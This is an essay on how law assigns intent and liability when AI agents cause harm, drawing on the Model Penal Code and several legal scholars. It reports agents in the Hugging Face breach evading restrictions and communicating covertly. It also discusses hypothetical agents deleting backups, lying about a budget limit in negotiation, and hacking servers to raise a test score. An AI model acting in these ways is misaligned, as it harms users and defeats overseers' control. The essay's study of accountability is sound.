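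The Hugging Face breach is a good example of how a company might be to blame for something it did not intend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In late May, one internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted in Fortune (2026), says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, whereas OpenAI's own summary says they "should have", which, unlike "could have", admits a fault.

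The warnings also make it hard to call the incident a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Nobody could have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, but people at OpenAI had already seen them get around the restrictions. It is harder to say which person was at fault. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the communication between agents was. List thinks that well-organised groups can be agents with free will in the same sense as people, so the company might be to blame even if no single employee is. OpenAI's share of the blame would then depend on what it knew and failed to do, whether or not its AI agents acted intentionally.

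## Intent in the law on harm done by AI systems

Criminal courts usually convict people only if they had a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. No court can convict an AI agent, because it is not a legal person, so prosecutors have to look for a guilty mind among the people who built or used it. Civil courts, which decide who pays for a loss, often need no proof of a guilty mind. Only a few legal results therefore depend on whether the agent on the server deleted the backups intentionally.

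### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a model for criminal statutes. The ALI Adviser's *Model Penal Code Section 2.02. General Requirements of Culpability* gives the Code's definitions of four mental states, which most US states use.

| Level | What it requires | What would put the employee at this level |
|---|---|---|
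| Purpose | Causing the result is her "conscious object" | She used the agent because she wanted the firm to lose its data |
| Knowledge | She is aware that the result is practically certain | She wanted only the space, but knew the agent would almost certainly delete the only copies |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She had seen the agent delete important files before, realised it might do so again, and ran it anyway |
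| Negligence | She should be aware of such a risk but isn't | It never occurred to her that the agent could reach the backups, though the danger was glaring |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. An ordinary lapse isn't enough, so an employee who gave a routine task to an agent with a good record is probably not guilty of anything.

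The man who pumps poisoned water for his wages is easier to classify under the Code than in philosophy. He knows that the water will almost certainly poison the household, so he poisons them knowingly but not purposely, and a court needn't decide whether he also does it intentionally. If an offence requires only recklessness, proof of knowledge or purpose is also enough. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecution has to prove at least recklessness. The terms vary between states. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, for example, uses "intentionally" where the Code uses "purposely".

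Prosecutors have to prove a mental state for each element of an offence, much as an action can be intentional under one description but not another. For example, a man may saw a plank purposely but be only negligent about whether it belongs to Smith.

If a statute made it a crime to destroy a company's records purposely, nobody in the backup case would be guilty. The employee wanted disk space, and the vendor wanted a product that worked. Even if the agent had destroyed the records on purpose, prosecutors would have nobody to charge. If the statute also covered reckless destruction, they could charge anyone who knew the agent was likely to destroy the records and let it run without a good reason.

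If the employee had instead wanted the records gone and used the agent to delete them, she would be guilty in much the same way as someone who sends a child to steal. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, calls this perpetration via another. It doesn't matter here whether the agent has intentions, because she has the guilty mind herself.

The Code's phrase "conscious object" makes its highest level hard to apply to an AI system. Someone could think that the agent deleted the backups intentionally but had no conscious object, because it isn't conscious. In practice, though, jurors infer a human defendant's conscious purpose from what the defendant did, without a separate test for consciousness.

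### How courts find intent they cannot see

In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court held that people could not be convicted of stealing government property without proof of criminal intent. But as Gervais and Nay point out, the Court accepted that jurors normally have to infer intent from the circumstances. If a man tries a locked door, then a window, and comes back with a crowbar, jurors will conclude that he meant to get in. This is why Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal when they meet obstacles.

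Courts can also treat someone as knowing a fact that they chose not to learn. Under this doctrine, called wilful blindness, a vendor that suspected its agent deleted backups and deliberately avoided testing it might not be able to claim ignorance. A vendor that never thought of testing for this would be at most negligent.

Companies have no minds of their own, but courts have convicted them of crimes since the early twentieth century. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual method, respondeat superior. Under this rule, a company is responsible for an employee's crime if the employee was doing her job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. The Model Penal Code has a stricter test, normally based on the mental states of senior officials.

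Some courts also combine what different employees know when deciding what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted a version of this collective knowledge doctrine. The doctrine could matter to a company in OpenAI's position before the Hugging Face breach, when one team knew things about the agents that some leaders did not. But combining their knowledge would not by itself show that anyone had consciously disregarded a risk.

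Courts can attribute intent to something without a mind, as they do with companies, but they usually do this by treating a person's intent as the company's. In the backup case no person intended the deletion, so a court could not find intent in the same way.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) think that courts can mostly do without the AI system's intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they hold that present AI agents do not have intentions in the way people do, and worry that companies might therefore escape liability by using AI for acts that create liability only when done intentionally.

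They compare an AI system to an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. The people and companies that use the system are its principals. Courts could hold them responsible in either of two ways:

- **Ascribing an intention.** Where a rule requires an intention, the court presumes that the AI system intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did.
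- **Applying an objective standard.** The court compares what the designers and users did with what reasonable people would have done, whatever they actually had in mind.

Ayres and Balkin argue that a company should never get an easier legal standard by replacing a person with an AI system. If a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and use the system. They would apply a higher standard than reasonable care when AI does work for which the law already holds people to one, such as a trustee's.

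Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Suppose a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real politician. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask what the chatbot knew. They would treat it as a possibly defective product and ask whether the developer had chosen the training material carefully, tested the model and installed filters. A person who asked for the list and published it would still be subject to the ordinary rules, with some adjustments. For instance, someone who set out to get damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not they were true, would count as having acted with malice.

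Ayres and Balkin think the law considers a speaker's state of mind in defamation cases mainly to protect liberty. People who fear being punished for an honest mistake may stop speaking, whereas a chatbot has no liberty to protect and no fear of lawsuits. But its developer may fear lawsuits and stop the chatbot from discussing politicians at all, which would also deprive readers of true information. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse malicious speakers just because people might like to hear them. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because readers would mostly lose accurate answers rather than malicious ones.

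The objective standard works well in the backup case. A court could ask whether the vendor should have made the agent request permission before deleting backups, and whether the firm should have kept a copy elsewhere. It wouldn't have to decide what went on inside the agent.

The presumption about intention is harder to accept. Ayres and Balkin support it with a rule that someone intends a result if she knows it is certain or substantially certain to follow, but the presumption covers any foreseeable result, which is a much broader category. An agent that was only 60% sure that the firm had no other copies could foresee the loss, so it would have intended the loss under the presumption but not under the rule they cite.

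Ayres and Balkin's proposal also seems better suited to compensation than to punishment. The two applications they work through, defamation and copyright, are about civil claims. An employee who carelessly deletes her firm's records by hand isn't guilty of destroying them purposely. If reasonable care became the test whenever an AI agent was involved, she could be guilty of that offence for carelessly letting an agent delete them. It may be fair to make her pay compensation for carelessness, but it is much harder to justify imprisoning her for an offence that requires purpose.

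### Legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility

Gervais and Nay also want people to answer for what AI systems do, but they think it is a mistake to reject AI intent because machines lack minds. In their view, judges use "intent" to decide who should be responsible, and have never used it simply to report what was in someone's head. They also hold that its function differs from one area of law to another.

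In contract law, intent determines whether someone is bound. *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954) concerned a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he was joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable person. In criminal law, intent helps determine how much someone is to blame. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, intent can widen a person's liability and expose them to extra damages.

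Gervais and Nay separate three layers of the problem:

- **Status:** whether an AI system is a legal person with rights of its own. They think it should not be.
- **Attribution:** whether a court should treat the system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal doctrine, and who should answer for it.
- **Governance:** which rules on liability, regulation and insurance would best control the risks and compensate people for harm.

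A court could therefore treat the deletion as intentional in a civil case without making the agent a person, and it could refuse to treat it as intentional in a criminal case. Gervais and Nay argue that attributing intent to a system does not make it a person in all but name, because a legal person's standing carries over from one doctrine to another, whereas a court can attribute intent under a single doctrine. Attribution also gives the system no rights and leaves a human or a company to pay.

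They propose five factors for deciding when to attribute intent. In the backup case, these would work roughly as follows.

- **Autonomy and initiative.** The agent chose the backups without being told to, which counts in favour of attributing intent.
- **Persistence.** If it met errors and tried other ways to free the space, this would count in favour too. A single command tells us little.
- **Inducing reliance.** It would matter if the vendor had designed the agent to seem trustworthy and the firm had relied on it for that reason.
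- **Opacity.** If nobody can reconstruct why the agent chose the backups, a court might demand less proof from the firm or draw conclusions against the vendor.
- **Context.** The case for attribution would be stronger if the server belonged to a hospital.

Of Gervais and Nay's factors, only autonomy and persistence look like evidence that the agent intended anything. A system doesn't become more purposeful because nobody understands it or because it runs in a hospital. Gervais and Nay can answer that the factors are meant to justify attributing intent for legal purposes, not to show that the agent had it. That answer is consistent, but it makes "intentional" a rather misleading label. A judge could say directly that the vendor has to explain the agent's behaviour because the vendor is best placed to do so.

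In practice, the two proposals often lead to the same result, but they may differ when an AI agent lies on behalf of a careful company. Suppose a company's agent invents a budget limit while negotiating a purchase, as agents did in Gervais and Nay's experiment, and the seller loses money by believing it. Gervais and Nay note that principals are generally liable for misrepresentations that agents make within their authority, even if the principals knew nothing about them. On this view, the company would probably have to pay. Under Ayres and Balkin's objective standard alone, it might not have to if it had taken all reasonable precautions. Ayres and Balkin could still conclude that it was liable by ascribing an intention to the agent.

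### Recklessness when someone deploys the system

Gervais and Nay want criminal courts to examine the decision to deploy an AI system rather than attribute guilt to the system itself. A company that releases an agent into a risky setting, knowing that the agent may pursue its task in harmful ways, could be reckless even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. They also suggest new endangerment offences, which would punish people for creating an unjustifiable risk whether or not harm followed. They want criminal law to remain a last resort.

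Recklessness would cover some cases in which nobody had a harmful purpose. But it requires a company to be aware of a substantial risk, and nearly everyone who uses AI knows in a general way that it can behave unexpectedly. If that general knowledge were enough, running any agent at all might be reckless. Gervais and Nay think that published evidence about how persistently agents pursue goals makes it harder to plead ignorance. Evidence from tests of the agent the company was using would be much stronger, and a previous deletion of backups would be stronger still.

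### The case for punishing an AI system

Sometimes nobody may be reckless or even careless. Abbott and Sarch begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin each week to buy something from an online marketplace and have it sent to a Swiss gallery. The program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police seized it in 2015 and later returned it with everything it had bought except the drugs.

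The artists had at least given the program access to that marketplace. Abbott and Sarch therefore imagine a shopping program for new Harvard students that learns to buy radioactive material from discussions of engineering projects, and students die as a result. The programmers took reasonable care, and nobody could have foreseen the purchase. Abbott and Sarch call this a Hard AI Crime, meaning that an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person is criminally to blame.

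Abbott and Sarch think there is a coherent case for punishing the AI system itself. Punishment might deter others, presumably by giving the people who build and own such systems a reason to prevent harm, and it would express society's condemnation. They answer the objection that a machine can't be guilty by arguing that criminal guilt consists in showing too little regard for interests the law protects. A company shows this if it learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. An AI system might show it by taking in information about people's interests and then acting without giving that information proper weight. Abbott and Sarch say this is legal guilt and doesn't make the system morally responsible.

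A court would also need to establish the system's mental state. Abbott and Sarch adapt Bratman's account of intention into a test for purpose. On this test, an AI system has the purpose of causing a result if it looks for ways to make the result more likely and changes its behaviour accordingly. For example, a driver who intends to hit a pedestrian will watch where the pedestrian goes and steer towards them, whereas a driver who merely foresees a collision won't adjust to make it more likely. To test for knowledge, a court could check whether the system affirms a claim when asked, relies on it in its plans and revises those plans when the claim turns out to be false.

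On this test, the agent on the server had the purpose of removing the backup files if it would have tried another command had the first one failed. It did not have the purpose of leaving the firm without its data unless it also did things whose only effect was to make recovery harder, such as disabling the recovery software. This result agrees with most formal definitions of intention. Additive and transformative theorists would probably disagree about the test for the same reasons they disagree about those definitions.

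It is also doubtful that anything we do to a machine counts as punishment. Abbott and Sarch point out that a prisoner is still being punished even if he wanted to go to prison, so punishment needn't feel bad to the person punished. But prison still takes something from him. They suggest that shutting down an AI system might be bad for it in the way that drought is bad for a plant. Pulling up a weed is bad for the weed in the same way, but it isn't punishment, so this sense of "bad" seems too weak to make shutting down a program a punishment.

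Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI systems isn't justified. It would require major changes to criminal law and expensive expert evidence about how each system works. It might also encourage people to treat machines as human, and gradually lead to machines gaining rights. They prefer to extend civil liability and make modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people. For example, every AI system could have a Responsible Person, normally its manufacturer or supplier, who would have a duty to supervise it and would commit an offence by unreasonably failing to do so. They also consider making the Responsible Person liable without fault, particularly where the penalty is only a fine. This would close the gap completely, but it could punish someone who did nothing wrong.

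### Whether making AI systems legal persons would help

An AI system would need some form of legal personality before a court could convict it. It wouldn't have to gain a right to vote or own property, since companies have only some of the rights people have. Abbott and Sarch say an AI system's legal personality could consist entirely of obligations. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts signed a letter opposing the idea.

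Gervais and Nay object that an AI system can't be deterred or shamed, and that its developer or user would bear the cost of any penalty anyway. Personhood might even help developers and users by letting them blame the system. Gervais and Nay compare AI systems to animals. When a dog known to bite hurts someone, a court makes its keeper pay without considering the dog's guilt.

Their alternative depends on finding a principal. AI agents sometimes operate with no identifiable human principal, according to the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that making the agents legal persons is neither necessary nor enough to solve this problem. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but they act through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. An AI agent can act without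 any such officeholder, and making it a legal person would not supply one.

I think the strongest objection to personhood as a remedy is that the firm could win its case and still get nothing if its agent were a person with no money and no human representative. Compulsory insurance would help, but a legislature could require whoever runs the agent to carry it without making the agent a person.

### Contracts, chatbots and new legislation

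In contract law, a court may need to know little about a machine's mind. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. So if the agent on the server had bought more storage instead of deleting the backups, the purchase could bind the firm. According to Gervais and Nay, the necessary intention comes from the firm's decision to use the agent for such transactions.

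The same reasoning covers a customer-service chatbot that promises a refund against company policy. If the company presented the chatbot as able to speak for it, and a customer reasonably relied on the promise, Gervais and Nay think there is a strong case for holding the company to it. The company couldn't avoid the obligation by saying that the AI had exceeded its authority, just as it couldn't if an employee had made the promise.

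The law is less clear when a dispute depends on what a party knew. Suppose an AI agent buys a thousand laptops at one dollar each after recording that the price must be a mistake. Nobody at the buyer's company knew about the price when they set up the agent, so their decision to use it doesn't establish whether the company knew. A court would have to decide whether to go by what the people knew or what the agent had recorded.

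Cases about harm have tended to concern how the system was designed. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* arose from the suicide of a fourteen-year-old boy who had become deeply attached to a chatbot. His family alleged that the company had designed the chatbot to keep users talking and to seem to care about them, without adequate safeguards for children. The company replied that the chatbot was a neutral tool and that its output was protected speech. In 2025, a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss the case on that basis and later refused to certify the question for an early appeal.

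Gervais and Nay emphasise that the court focused on whether the company's decisions had created an unreasonable risk and didn't treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. But a ruling at this stage decides only whether claims may go forward, not whether the design caused the boy's death or whether the company was liable for it.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal court held that recommending a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video was TikTok's own conduct, although someone else had made the video. The company therefore couldn't rely on the immunity US law gives platforms for other people's content. The court attributed the algorithm's recommendation to TikTok without deciding that the algorithm had intended anything. Gervais and Nay accept that such rulings don't adopt their theory of intent.

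Legislators can also remove the question of intent from a statute. A bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023 would have dropped the requirement of a guilty mind for certain breaches of securities law involving AI. It would have made companies liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies before any harm occurs and largely leaves compensation to other rules. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it has since withdrawn. Under the directive, courts would in some cases have presumed that a fault caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. This would have helped claimants who couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had done, but the presumption was about causation and didn't address the system's intentions.

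### When the system's own intentions would matter

If the firm sues the vendor for selling a defective agent, it makes no difference whether the agent acted intentionally. The court needs to know how the vendor designed and tested the agent and what warnings the vendor gave. The agent's intent also makes no difference if prosecutors accuse a manager of recklessness, since they have to prove what she knew. Facts about how the agent pursues goals are still useful evidence, because they help show which harms people could have foreseen.

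The vendor would not escape liability by proving that the agent had acted intentionally, either. Employers are often liable for what their employees do on purpose in the course of their work, so proof of intent could make a principal's position worse.

An AI system's own intentions would matter most if a legislature decided to punish AI systems for crimes that require purpose. Courts would then need something like the test Abbott and Sarch propose, and would have to decide whether passing it is enough to establish intent, which philosophers dispute. Courts don't face this question under present law.

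They could also matter when only people or companies can be liable. A company is normally criminally liable for an employee's conduct only if she acted at least partly for its benefit. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, they would have to decide what an agent was trying to do. The agent that deleted the backups was doing the firm's work, but one that broke into another company's servers to get a better test score would be harder to classify. A court could avoid the problem by asking only whether the company had set the agent up to perform that kind of action.

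Intent would also matter to engineers who want AI systems to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should be designed to obey the law because they will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Following a rule that forbids an action outright is fairly simple. But some statutes forbid an action only when it is done purposely or knowingly, and an agent can't tell whether it would be breaking such a statute unless someone has decided what would count as its purpose or knowledge. The engineers would need that decision before the agent acted, whether or not any court ever held the agent responsible.
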